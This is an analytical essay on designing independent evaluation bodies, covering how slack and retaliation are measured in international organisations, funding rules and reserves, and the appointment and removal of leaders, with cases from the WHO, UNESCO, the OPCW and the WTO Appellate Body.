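The two exceptions were the UN's food agency, the FAO, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. FAO management had strong control over staffing, but the agency's slack score was only 0.3. Heldt and colleagues point to its centralised structure, precise mandate and reliance on temporary workers. In one year it issued 6,477 short-term and non-staff contracts, almost twice its number of regular staff. An evaluator should not copy this reliance on temporary workers, because people who will soon need another contract are badly placed to resist pressure. At the Office on Drugs and Crime, donors influenced staffing through earmarked money, yet the slack score was 1. Only a few states had that influence, and the other three conditions were all present.

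The staffing result is more robust than the two paths. If each sign of slack counts only once, the ILO's slack score drops to 0.3. The combination of conditions it shares with two other organisations then has a consistency of 0.87, below the cut-off, so favourable staffing and wide access no longer suffice for slack without extensive delegation or a vague mandate. The necessity figure for staffing, by contrast, rises to almost 0.90. However, the coders took most of their evidence about staffing and slack from the same inspection reports, so an inspector who disliked how an organisation was run could have raised both scores.

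### When an honest report counts as slack

Suppose Alder, the invented dam inspectorate, correctly reports that a member state's largest dam is unsafe. The member states respond by ordering an outside review of Alder and cutting its budget, which gives Alder a slack score of 0.7. If the smaller budget forces it to dismiss inspectors, the score rises to 1, although the cut and the dismissals come from one decision. Alder would get the same score if it had received these penalties because its inspectors copied last year's reports without visiting any dams. If it had withheld the finding, nobody would have punished it and it would score 0.

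The measure therefore cannot distinguish slack from retaliation, and a low score for an evaluator could reflect capture. ICAO's secretariat had little opportunity to do anything its member states disliked, because they took part in its day-to-day management and controlled its recruitment. The first two signs, regular outside reviews and an audit committee, are also sensible ways to keep an evaluator accountable, so mechanical scoring could give a well-designed body 0.7 for having both.

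UNCTAD shows how hard it is to interpret a real budget cut. The inspection report behind the score, Fontaine Ortiz's *Review of Management and Administration in the United Nations Conference on Trade* (2012), records that developed countries reduced their contributions from about $21.2 million to $13.8 million between 2007 and 2010, while developing countries raised theirs from $7.6 million to $9.4 million. Fontaine Ortiz attributes the overall fall partly to the financial crisis and partly to donors' complaints about poor management and unclear spending, so on this account the donors were reacting to slack.

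In South Centre's *Silencing the Message or the Messenger …. Or Both?* (2012), almost 50 former UNCTAD officials allege that developed countries wanted to silence research that had long warned about deregulated finance. The governments said they wanted to make UNCTAD more effective and avoid duplicating other bodies' work, according to a statement from campaign groups in HRonlinePH's *Civil Society Press Statement April 25th 2012* (2012), but the groups did not believe them. The former officials were not neutral either. One of them, Yilmaz Akyüz, was by then chief economist of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, as Global Issues' *Speaking Out in Defence of UNCTAD* (2012) noted.

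The contributions support neither account very well. UNCTAD (2012) replied to the inspectors that contributions had reached a record $44.37 million in 2011, and that if the earlier fall showed a loss of interest, the rise should count as a vote of confidence. The total does not show whether the donors who had cut their contributions came back, but it makes lasting displeasure less likely. The contributions also paid almost entirely for technical help to individual countries, so cutting them would have been a poor way to punish the researchers. The former officials worried mainly about negotiations over UNCTAD's future work programme, and none of the four signs would show a narrower mandate.

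UNCTAD may still have been badly run. Fontaine Ortiz found that it took an average of 236 days to fill a post, against a target of 120. But this figure is direct evidence about UNCTAD's work, which a scorer can check without guessing why donors paid less. The figure also needs to be compared with those of other departments. UNCTAD pointed out that in 2011 none of the 26 UN departments assessed had met its recruitment-time target.

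Heldt and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that states may cut an organisation's budget or staff because their own preferences have changed, because of corruption in the organisation or because its work has become politicised. Their measure also misses slack that nobody has punished yet. They use four signs instead of one to reduce these problems, and check the scores against other studies and reports. They add that slack can be useful, citing the European Central Bank's active role in the euro crisis. Using several signs helps if their errors are unrelated, but it does not help much against retaliation, because an angry funder can order a review, cut the budget and force out staff all at once.

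### Signs that would separate slack from retaliation

A scorer can keep the four signs as a record of conflict between an evaluator and its principals, and judge the cause separately. Six checks would help.

| Check | Points to slack | Points to retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Complaints about the work predate the unwelcome report | The first complaint follows the report |
| Outside re-check | The finding fails | The finding holds up |
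| Who acts | States with no stake in the finding also want action | The state that the report criticises leads |
| What they cut | The activities that performed badly | The unit that wrote the report |
| Similar bodies | The funder spares them | The funder spares them, except those that also criticised it |
| Way back | Better methods would restore the money | Only a different conclusion would |

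If the funder cuts every similar body by the same amount, the cause is probably a shortage of money rather than slack or retaliation. The scorer should also check whether the principal has changed, as the Senate subcommittee had, because a new government may punish an evaluator for following the old one's instructions.

Timing is the easiest of these to check but also the easiest to manipulate. A funder with an old grudge can wait for a weak report before making cuts, and an evaluator that expects a cut can publish something critical first so that the cut looks like revenge. The outside re-check deserves the most weight because it tests the finding itself. Whoever runs it should also re-examine some reports that nobody complained about. Otherwise a funder could have every critical report re-checked while favorable ones went unexamined.

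An evaluator may be right about one dam and still have skipped inspections at ten others, and a state may use the skipped inspections as an excuse to punish the evaluator for the correct finding. In that case a scorer should record both slack by the evaluator and retaliation by the state. If the checks disagree, "unclear" is a better entry than a numerical score such as 0.7.

### How principals regain control

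Some evaluators stop doing their job, and their principals then need a way to correct them. Research on delegation suggests that this is easier when the principals monitor the agent directly and regularly, the organisation is not split into semi-independent parts, and the threat of sanctions is credible. Political scientists call direct, routine checks "police patrols". With "fire alarms", principals rely on outsiders such as courts, interest groups or a separate inspection body to report problems.

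In May and June 2015, during the Greek debt crisis, European Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker opened talks with Greece's prime minister about a bridging loan from an EU fund, although eurozone governments opposed it. Germany's finance minister, supported by the Netherlands and Finland, objected that the Commission had exceeded its mandate and proposed taking away some of its powers. The governments regained control quickly. Their finance ministers and officials already received regular reports through several committees, the Commission's staff on the ground reported to a single department in Brussels, and the threat to the Commission's powers was credible.

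The WHO was much harder to control. In the 1980s the United States and some other members thought the secretariat had exceeded its mandate by favouring the demands of developing countries. Member states cut the organisation's regular budget and earmarked more of their money for particular programmes. Voluntary funds rose from 40% of the budget in 1980 to over 70% by 2011. The secretariat agreed to carry out only a third of the recommendations that UN inspectors made in 2001. Members then added an internal oversight office, an expert committee and an external auditor.

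These measures had limited effect because power in the WHO was spread over six regional offices and 154 country offices. The regions chose their own directors, so the full membership could not threaten to dismiss them. When the African office refused to give the external auditor information, the auditor resigned. Staff numbers fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998 but later rose to over 6,000 as money came in from other sources. By 2014 the Gates Foundation was giving $256 million in voluntary funds, not far below the $300 million the United States gave in total.

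Two cases cannot show which of the three conditions matters most, because the Commission had all of them and the WHO largely lacked them. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since stopping one negotiation is simpler than redirecting a worldwide organisation. Earmarking gave WHO donors a lot of control over individual programmes, while the membership as a whole struggled to control the secretariat.

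All three conditions carry a risk when applied to an evaluator, because they can help principals stop an honest inspectorate as well as a negligent one. Regular monitoring is the least dangerous, provided it doesn't interfere with the verdict, and it can expose shirking before anyone has to threaten the budget. Sanctions need stricter limits, and principals should be able to penalise bad work only after it has been rechecked by an outsider whom the criticised party did not choose.

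## Setting the funding rules of international bodies

The harm a single state can do to an evaluator by refusing to pay depends on the funding rules. *Money and Multilateralism* (2015), by the political scientist Erin Graham, treats these rules as part of an organisation's system of government. The two most important rules are whether members must pay and whether a payer may restrict what its money is for. When members owe fixed dues and vote on one budget, they decide together what the organisation does, but the vote decides much less when each donor sets the purpose of its own contribution. In 2023 about 81% of the UN's development and humanitarian funding was voluntary and earmarked, according to Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*.

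### Who can stop each kind of payment

| Source of money | Who can withhold it | How fast | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Any member state, in breach of its obligations | At the next due date | A growing debt and eventually the loss of its vote |
| Unrestricted gifts | The donor | When the current gift ends | Some goodwill |
| Earmarked contributions | The donor | At once, if the agreement allows it | The project the donor wanted |
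| Fees for services | Each user separately | When the user next needs the service | The service |
| Investment or lending income | No single member | Slowly, through markets or a refusal of new capital | Lower returns or less lending |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has handed over the capital | – | – |
| Multi-year replenishment | Each donor | At the next pledging round, usually every few years | Some goodwill |

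States can pay their assessed contributions late for a long time before facing any consequence, even though this kind of funding looks the safest. The WHO can suspend a member's vote only when the member's arrears reach two full years' dues, as Just Security explains. In 2025 the United States owed three quarters of that year's unpaid WHO dues, and 46 other states also failed to pay on time, Think Global Health reports. Arrears at the WHO's cancer research agency, IARC, rose from €6.5 million to €10.2 million in the same year, according to its *Annual Financial Report Year 2025*.

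Unrestricted gifts let an organisation choose how to spend its money, but they don't make its income secure. In 2022 more than 60% of government contributions to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, were unearmarked, compared with 9% at the refugee agency UNHCR, according to Forced Migration Review. But after the United States stopped funding UNRWA in 2018, other states made up only a fraction of the loss, and by 2020 the agency's budget had shrunk by more than a third.

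Earmarked money carries the same risk and can disappear halfway through a project. When the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, it ended several agreements immediately. The organisation lost $259 million it had not yet spent, according to the WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Some income that looks self-earned also depends on donors. The WHO expected $662 million for 2024–25 from programme support costs, an overhead charge on voluntary contributions. It can use this money flexibly, but the charge brings in less when donors give less.

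Members have much less financial leverage over a development bank that lives on interest from its loans, because they cannot withhold what borrowers owe. They regain some leverage when the bank needs more capital. An endowment removes even that leverage, but few evaluators will get one large enough. A body that spends $10 million a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually needs $250 million. An endowed evaluator also needs some other way for readers to punish bad work, since nobody can cut its income.

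A body funded through replenishments can go a few years between fundraising rounds, but each round puts all its income at risk at once. The vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, are both operating on less than they sought in their latest rounds.

### What earmarking does to the work

Donors earmark contributions because they want an international organisation's expertise without giving up control of their money. Parliaments and auditors at home also ask what their country's contribution achieved, which a donor cannot show once its money has gone into a common budget.

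*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) tests whether this control lowers performance. It compares earmarked with core-funded projects among 7,571 that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years. It measures performance by the rating that each organisation's evaluators gave its design and supervision of a project, converted to a six-point scale.

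Earmarked World Bank projects scored slightly lower, by about 0.07 points. But donors might earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues used the share of earmarked projects within each type of loan in each year to predict which projects were earmarked. This method gave a much larger loss of about 0.47 points. It assumes that a loan type's popularity with donors affects performance only through earmarking, once the model accounts for how well other loans of that type performed. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on either.

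Among 3,093 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable core-funded ones. Heinzel and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra reporting and donor relations that earmarked money brings.

The pattern was weaker at other institutions. The African Development Bank also showed a statistically significant loss in performance, but the Asian and Caribbean banks did not, and the Caribbean sample had only 14 projects. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the estimate was positive but not significant. The loss at the World Bank was in the Bank's own work, and Heinzel and colleagues did not find a robust effect on whether projects achieved their objectives.

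The best-supported objection to earmarking an evaluator's funding is that it uses up staff time. The study did not measure whether earmarking affects honesty. But earmarking also lets a donor control what gets inspected, since the donor can pay for an inspection of one country's dams and not those of an ally.

Donors steer spending this way more in some organisations than in others. Patz and Thorvaldsdottir (2020), in *Drivers of Expenditure Allocation in the IOM*, compared UNHCR with the International Organization for Migration (IOM), using donor contributions and spending in each country from 1999 to 2016. UNHCR's spending followed need. A 10% rise in a country's refugee population was associated with a rise of almost 6% in spending there, so spending per refugee fell by about 4%. The IOM's spending did not respond to refugee numbers in the same way, and it shifted with donors' interests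 much more than UNHCR's did.

Both organisations get most of their money from voluntary contributions, so dependence on donors does not by itself determine where the money goes. The difference may arise because UNHCR has a legal mandate to protect a defined group of people, whom anyone can count, while the IOM sells its services project by project. The comparison cannot prove this, because the two differ in many other ways. An evaluator could still adopt a similarly clear basis for its work by publishing a rule for choosing what it evaluates, for example one based on a dam's age and the number of people living below it. A donor that wanted to spare one country would then have to ask for a visible exception.

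### The WHO after the US withdrawal

In its early years the WHO was funded entirely by assessed contributions, according to The Sun Malaysia's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. By 2020–21 they covered only 16% of its approved budget. In 2022 the member states agreed to raise them in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31, the WHO said when members approved its latest budget. Health Policy Watch reports that the increase for 2026–27 was the second 20% rise in a row.

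The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and formally left a year later. The US health department's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* attributes the decision to the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its refusal to reform and its lack of independence. The United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid. According to RNZ (2026), the State Department disputed that US law required payment before departure.

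The WHO had expected $1,148 million in assessed contributions for 2024–25, or 23% of its base budget, but cut the forecast to $887 million, or 18%, because one member had stopped paying. This shortfall explains most of a decline that *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, presents as evidence that members are constraining the WHO. The members had not reversed the 2022 decision.

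In March 2025 the WHO had or expected 96% of the money in its base budget, but it was $317 million short for salaries that year because it could not move earmarked money to where it was needed. Work on access to essential health services had 111% of its planned funding, while work on preparing countries for emergencies had 50%.

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) puts the total shortfall after the withdrawal at $1.3 billion, or 18% of the previous budget. WHO members cut the planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the number of departments at headquarters fell from 67 to 36. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that staff numbers had fallen by 9.4% by December 2025 and that delegates expected the reduction to reach nearly a quarter by mid-2026. The fund that pays for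 the first response to an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million, while Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda.

The WHO stopped some work altogether, giving up scientific leadership of certain tuberculosis trial platforms and of newborn-health trials across several countries, and moved some disease surveillance to Germany. It kept its role in setting standards for trials and their ethics. CGD doubts that the core work is protected, because much of it happens at headquarters, which took the deepest cuts. The WHO also still depended on earmarked funding. Only 8% of the voluntary money supporting the programme budget in 2025 was fully flexible or restricted only by theme.

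The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the cuts would have been catastrophic without the first two increases in dues, APA News reports. He had campaigned for those increases, so his claim is worth checking against the figures. The WHO drafted its new dues on a "78% model", which leaves out the American 22%. The remaining members owe about $1,075 million for 2026–27, compared with roughly $746 million at the old rates. The extra $330 million or so is useful, at about 8% of the new base budget, but it is less than a third of the $1.1 billion that members cut from the plan.

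Those dues would cover about a quarter of the base budget if everyone paid. That share rose partly because the budget shrank, so a designer who sets a target for assessed income should state it as an amount of money as well as a percentage.

The WHO's penalties for not paying dues have had little force. Members agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, but this matters little to the US, which says it has already left. China is now the largest assessed contributor, though it gave little voluntarily in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Members will decide on the next increase in dues in May 2027.

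### UNESCO after the vote on Palestine

UNESCO lost its largest funder over a single decision, and the consequence was known in advance. US laws of 1990 and 1994 bar the government from funding any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. On 31 October 2011, UNESCO's members voted 107 to 14 to admit it. The United States immediately stopped paying its dues, which were about $80 million a year, or 22% of the regular budget.

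The executive board only recommended the admission, and the General Conference, where every member has a vote, decided it. Heldt and colleagues instead attribute the decision to the board, and describe the episode as slippage by the secretariat, which they say supported the admission. But other principals outvoted the United States, and when it cut off the organisation, it punished staff who had no power to reverse the result.

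UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. For 2014–15 its members approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million. This 22% reduction almost exactly matched the American share. But Palestine remained a member. The World Heritage Committee, whose members are also states, added the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem to the World Heritage List in 2012 and the old town of Hebron in 2017, over strong American and Israeli objections.

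The threat may have worked better on other organisations. Within days of the UNESCO vote, Palestinian officials shelved plans to apply to more UN agencies, after the UN secretary-general warned of the financial consequences. A funder can therefore gain influence by punishing one body even if that body never gives in.

The United States lost its vote in UNESCO in 2013 because it had withheld its contributions, and it left at the end of 2018. Congress had to waive the funding ban before the country could rejoin in 2023, by which time its arrears exceeded $600 million. In July 2025 the government announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026, partly because of Palestine's membership.

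UNESCO is better prepared this time. It says American money now makes up about 8% of its total budget, which includes voluntary contributions. That figure isn't comparable with the 22% of 2011, which was the American share of the dues alone and is still 22%. UNESCO has reduced its dependence mainly by raising more money from other donors, who can also stop giving.

The two cases show how quickly one state can reduce an organisation's capacity, and that an organisation can lose money without reversing the decision that provoked the loss. Both concern open conflicts, which leave a record, so neither shows whether staff held back a finding to keep a funder happy.

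### Living on fees

An international body can operate with little money from its member states. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs the international system for filing patent applications, gets well over nine tenths of its income from fees and only a few per cent from member states' contributions. A government that withheld its dues would therefore barely affect the budget.

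No single customer has much power over WIPO. In 2024 the largest applicant, the Chinese company Huawei, filed about 6,600 of some 274,000 international patent applications, or 2.4%. But applicants from China together filed about a quarter. If a government could persuade its companies to file elsewhere, it would have roughly as much power over WIPO's income as the United States had over UNESCO's through its dues. That would be slow and would deprive the companies of a service they want, so the threat is less credible than a threat to withhold dues. Member states also keep some control over WIPO because they approve its budget and set its main fees.

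Fee funding raises little concern at WIPO because national and regional offices, rather than WIPO itself, decide whether an applicant deserves a patent. The European Patent Office judges applications, and it can earn renewal fees for years on a patent it grants but not on an application it has refused. This gives it a financial reason to grant patents, whether or not its examiners act on it.

Fee-payers become a new threat to a body's independence when they are also the auditees and can take their business elsewhere, or when a favourable verdict brings the body more money. The body can remove much of this pressure by charging every auditee the same fee whatever the verdict and by making payment compulsory, for example through a levy on AI companies. The auditees may still lobby together for lower fees. A body with thousands of small payers can easily resist any one of them, but may have trouble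 resisting their trade association.

### Calculating the cost of a funder's exit

A designer can estimate a body's exposure from three figures: what the largest funder pays each year (L), how much the body holds in reserves that it may spend on anything (R), and how much it could save each year without abandoning its main task (C). The reserves then last for

months = 12R / (L − C)

The body can carry on indefinitely if the savings are at least as large as the loss. Suppose Alder, the invented dam inspectorate, is funded by assessed contributions, Birch, the small institute, is funded mainly by one foundation's grant, and Cedar, a third invented body, is funded by fees from the dam operators it inspects.

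| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $40m | $6m | $20m |
| Largest funder pays | $8.8m | $4.5m | $3m |
| **Share lost** | **22%** | **75%** | **15%** |
| Unrestricted reserves | $10m | $1.5m | $10m |
| **Months covered, no savings** | **14** | **4** | **40** |
| Months covered, saving 10% of the budget | 25 | 5 | 120 |

Alder and Birch both hold reserves worth 25% of a year's spending, but without its largest funder Alder could last more than a year and Birch only four months. Cutting spending by 10% would widen the gap, since it would give Alder almost another year and Birch less than three extra weeks.

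The timing of a funder's exit can matter more than the size of the reserves. Birch has enough reserves for four months. If its foundation announces that it is leaving when 18 months remain on a grant it cannot cancel, Birch has 22 months to find another donor, compared with four if the announcement comes the day before renewal. A foundation that decides on renewal two years before the money runs out protects Birch more than doubling its reserves would.

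Cedar is much less secure than it looks if its payers act together. If its three largest operators each pay $3 million and all stop paying after a critical report, Cedar loses 45% of its income and its reserves last about 13 months, slightly less than Alder's. The calculation should therefore cover both the largest single funder and any group of funders with a common reason to leave.

An evaluator should also be able to spend its reserves without asking its members for permission, because it may have just criticised them. In 2025 WHO could use its reserves for staff costs only after its members agreed to suspend a financial regulation, according to Devex's *Member states allow WHO to use reserves for salaries and severance* (2025).

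### Choosing the mix

- Assessed contributions suit a body that has to judge states, because a state that withholds them at least runs up a debt. A ceiling on the largest share helps: at 10%, Alder's reserves would last 30 months instead of 14. The drawback is that other states must agree to pay more.
- Unrestricted gifts are worth taking if the body could survive without them. An evaluator should refuse earmarks that let a donor choose the target or the question, even when the money is badly needed.
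- Multi-year pledges suit bodies that cannot get compulsory dues. Pledges that end in different years are safer than one large replenishment.
- Fees work if every auditee must pay and none can choose a rival. Someone other than the auditees should set the rate, and it should not depend on the verdict.
- An endowment gives a small evaluator the strongest protection, provided its donors are willing to give up control and an outside body can still check its work.
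- Whatever the mix, reserves should cover at least a year without the largest funder, under rules that let the evaluator use them without asking the funders first.

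## Appointing, staffing and removing the people in charge

An evaluator with a secure budget is still vulnerable if a government it criticises can choose its director, refuse the director a second term or recall inspectors on loan from that government. The best-known safeguard is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, which binds both officials and member states. The Secretary-General and the staff must not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. In return, member states must respect the "exclusively international character" of the officials' responsibilities and must not try to influence how the officials carry them out.

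Article 100 bans instructions from governments, but a government seldom needs to instruct an official who knows it controls her next contract. The article also sets no penalty for a state that violates it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the rules on who is appointed, for how long, and who can remove them.

Many organisations divide the power to appoint people between two bodies. The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. For the European Court of Human Rights, each government nominates three candidates and a parliamentary assembly elects one of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Procedure for the election of judges to the European Court* (2025). This gives a government less control than if it appointed the judge directly, though it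 can still nominate three people who all suit it.

### Removing a head by vote

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The OPCW checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its members renewed his term by acclamation in 2000, a year early, so that he would serve until May 2005. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* sets out what happened next:

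- On 28 February 2002 the US representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign.
- On 21 March the United States, a major contributor to the budget, put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all Council members, so it failed.
- The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.
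- In July 2003 the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, set the decision aside.

Only 48 of the 98 states that took part voted to remove him, but they made up 87% of those that voted yes or no, so even a rule requiring two-thirds of votes cast would not have saved him. The Council's rule would have saved him, because under it an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

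The OPCW argued that dismissing its director-general was a political decision, which no employment tribunal could review. The tribunal replied that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. It found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in him, extremely vague. It held that a fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation, and that this protection would disappear if the members could end the term whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

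Bustani won his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by his own account the OPCW had found a replacement within two months. The OPCW had to pay the award, rather than the state that had led the campaign against him. Such an outcome might not deter a government that wants to remove an inspector.

He may also have been a poor manager. The United States accused him of financial mismanagement, secrecy and destroying staff morale, and the OPCW told the tribunal that some states had accepted his second term only because nobody else was available. The tribunal did not decide whether any of this was true, or whether the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, as he alleged.

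The Chemical Weapons Convention contained a rule for appointing the director-general but none for dismissing him. Hanretty and Koop's work on national regulators suggested that rules that don't mention dismissal can go with strong independence. At the OPCW, however, a majority voted to dismiss the director-general, Bustani, without such a rule. A charter should state the grounds for removal, who decides whether they are met, and how many members must agree. It should also name the tribunal that hears an appeal. UNESCO had put such a clause in its director-general's contract in 1999, while much of the OPCW's defence disputed that the tribunal could hear Bustani's case at all.

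### Leaving the seats empty

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members with four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Under WTO rules, member states appoint them by consensus, so any one state can block a candidate.

The United States began by opposing individual appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom it had itself nominated, and in 2014 it opposed Kenya's candidate, James Gathii, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (2021). In 2016 it openly based a reappointment decision on a judge's rulings, refusing a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and complaining of "abstract discussions" in his opinions.

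From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment and reappointment to the WTO Appellate Body, whoever the candidate was. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, leaving the body unable to hear new appeals (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). The last member's term ended in November 2020.

The block also weakened the panels below the Appellate Body. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal against it is pending, so a losing state can now stop a ruling by appealing to a body with no members. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025) counted 31 pending appeals. In February 2026 the United States added another, against a ruling on its own tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). On 24 November 2026,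 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), and the United States again refused.

The time a blockade needs depends on the length of the terms. Suppose a body has n members whose terms of T years end at even intervals, and it needs q members to decide a case. A state that blocks every appointment will stop it after about

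(n − q + 1) × T / n years

For the Appellate Body, this gives 5 × 4/7, or 2.9 years, close to how long the actual blockade took. With nine-year terms, the blockade would have taken 6.4 years, longer than one presidential term. Even that would not have been enough, because the Biden administration continued the policy.

The United States had a case, which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It accused the judges of missing their 90-day deadline, deciding cases after their terms had ended, and creating obligations that states had never accepted. USTR has since listed 56 examples of overreach. Some other governments shared some of these criticisms, while defenders of the body blamed vague treaty texts and a lack of resources. Several governments also attributed the delays to the vacancies, but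 the vacancies cannot fully explain them, since USTR dates the routine lateness from 2011.

An Appellate Body ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner of the case, agreed to reject it, so blocking appointments was one of the few things a dissatisfied state could do alone. USTR still argues, in its *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), that filling the seats would restore the conditions that caused the problem. But leaving them empty stopped appeals for everyone, including states whose disputes had nothing to do with the American complaint.

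If filling a vacancy takes consensus, any member can shut the body down by blocking appointments, so the rules need a default for when members cannot agree. For example, sitting appointees could stay until they are replaced, or a majority of members could fill the vacancy after a deadline. The default should be in the founding treaty. The WTO's Appellate Body let departing appointees finish their cases under a rule it had written itself, and this became one of the United States' complaints.

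Adding a default later is much harder. Pan proposes that the WTO's General Council appoint Appellate Body members by majority vote, and that it fill fewer than the full seven seats to signal that this is an emergency repair. Critics doubt that such a vote would be legal, worry that it would weaken the tradition of consensus, and do not want to lose leverage for reform. The United States might also respond by blocking the Appellate Body's budget. Instead, a group of WTO members set up a substitute based on arbitration in 2020. By March 2026 it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Joining is voluntary, and the United States was not among the founding members.

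### Whether secure terms change behaviour

Judges provide some of the best evidence on tenure because many sign their opinions. Each country has one judge at the European Court of Human Rights, who also sits in cases against that country. Until 2010 these judges could serve a second term, for which they needed their government's nomination. A reform then gave them a single nine-year term.

Judges deferred to their home states significantly less after a reform replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms, according to research cited in *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023). Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, reports that judges on single terms wrote more opinions, that more of these criticised the state that had appointed them, and that fewer defended it. The reform applied immediately to judges already on the court, so governments cannot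 have produced the whole effect by choosing different people. But because the reform both ended reappointment and lengthened terms, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Hermansen and Naurin examined all 248 possible reappointments at the European Union's court between 1952 and 2020. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms. Although the court does not reveal how they vote, a judge was significantly less likely to get another term if a government with different politics had taken over since the judge's appointment. But governments also tended to keep judges who had held influential positions, when the court gave out those positions selectively. They were therefore relying partly on the opinion of the judge's colleagues. Hermansen and Naurin question the common view that renewable terms weaken independence, because a judge whose votes are secret cannot easily earn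 a new term by voting as the government wishes.

The head of an evaluation body is in a different position, because she signs her reports and every funder can read them. The human rights court is the closer comparison, and that comparison supports a single term. However, 17 of the 24 international courts active in 2014 allowed reappointment.

Legal scholars describe a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer for their record through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* argues that independence should come first, usually together with transparency. That combination suits an evaluator, because its readers need to see who reached a finding and why.

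A long term cannot correct a bad appointment. Voeten, in *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, found that judges at the human rights court differed mainly in how activist or restrained they were, and that neither their legal culture nor their country's human rights record explained the difference. A government that knows its candidates can pick someone whose sincere opinions suit it, and then has no need to pressure her later.

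Secure tenure also protects heads who are lazy, incompetent or biased. Someone who proves unsuitable in the first year of a nine-year term could do eight more years of damage. The studies of judges do not show which term length is best, but a single term of about seven years, with a workable procedure for dismissal, seems a reasonable compromise for an inspectorate.

### Staff, secondees and the next job

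Even a director with a perfect contract depends on the inspectors. The UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, with due regard to recruiting from many countries. In practice this means advertising posts, comparing candidates against published criteria and leaving the final decision to the head of the organisation. Such staffing rules were associated with slack in the UN study, so someone outside the organisation should audit how the head uses them.

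Secondment is the usual way to bypass competitive hiring. A government lends one of its officials, often continues to pay her, and takes her back afterwards. Secondees can bring expertise that a small inspectorate could not afford, but their promotion depends on an employer that may be under inspection. There is much less direct evidence on whether this changes their behaviour than there is for judges, but evidence from the human rights court suggests that people take notice of whoever controls their next appointment. For a secondee, that is her own government.

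Donors can create a similar dependence without lending staff. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1513* (2025) concerns an employee of UNITAR, the UN's training institute, whose salary came from a donor, AGFUND. In July 2022 the donor said it would pay the salary only from mid-November. UNITAR had no other money for him and put him on unpaid leave for the rest of his temporary appointment. Whatever the donor's reasons, a UN employee lost his pay because of a decision made outside the UN. An evaluator should pay its inspectors from general funds, so that no donor can cut off a particular inspector's salary.

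Employment rules cannot prevent a lawsuit or an arrest over a report, but immunity can protect an evaluator from both. Under a 1946 convention, UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. The Secretary-General must waive this immunity if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the UN. An evaluator needs the same limited protection, which does not cover bribery or a car accident outside work.

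Rules on later employment matter more when directors serve a single term. A director who cannot be reappointed has to find other work, and a government or company she has inspected may be well placed to offer it. The charter can bar her from such jobs for a few years, but it should then provide for her to be paid for part of that time. Otherwise only people who are wealthy or close to retirement will want the post.

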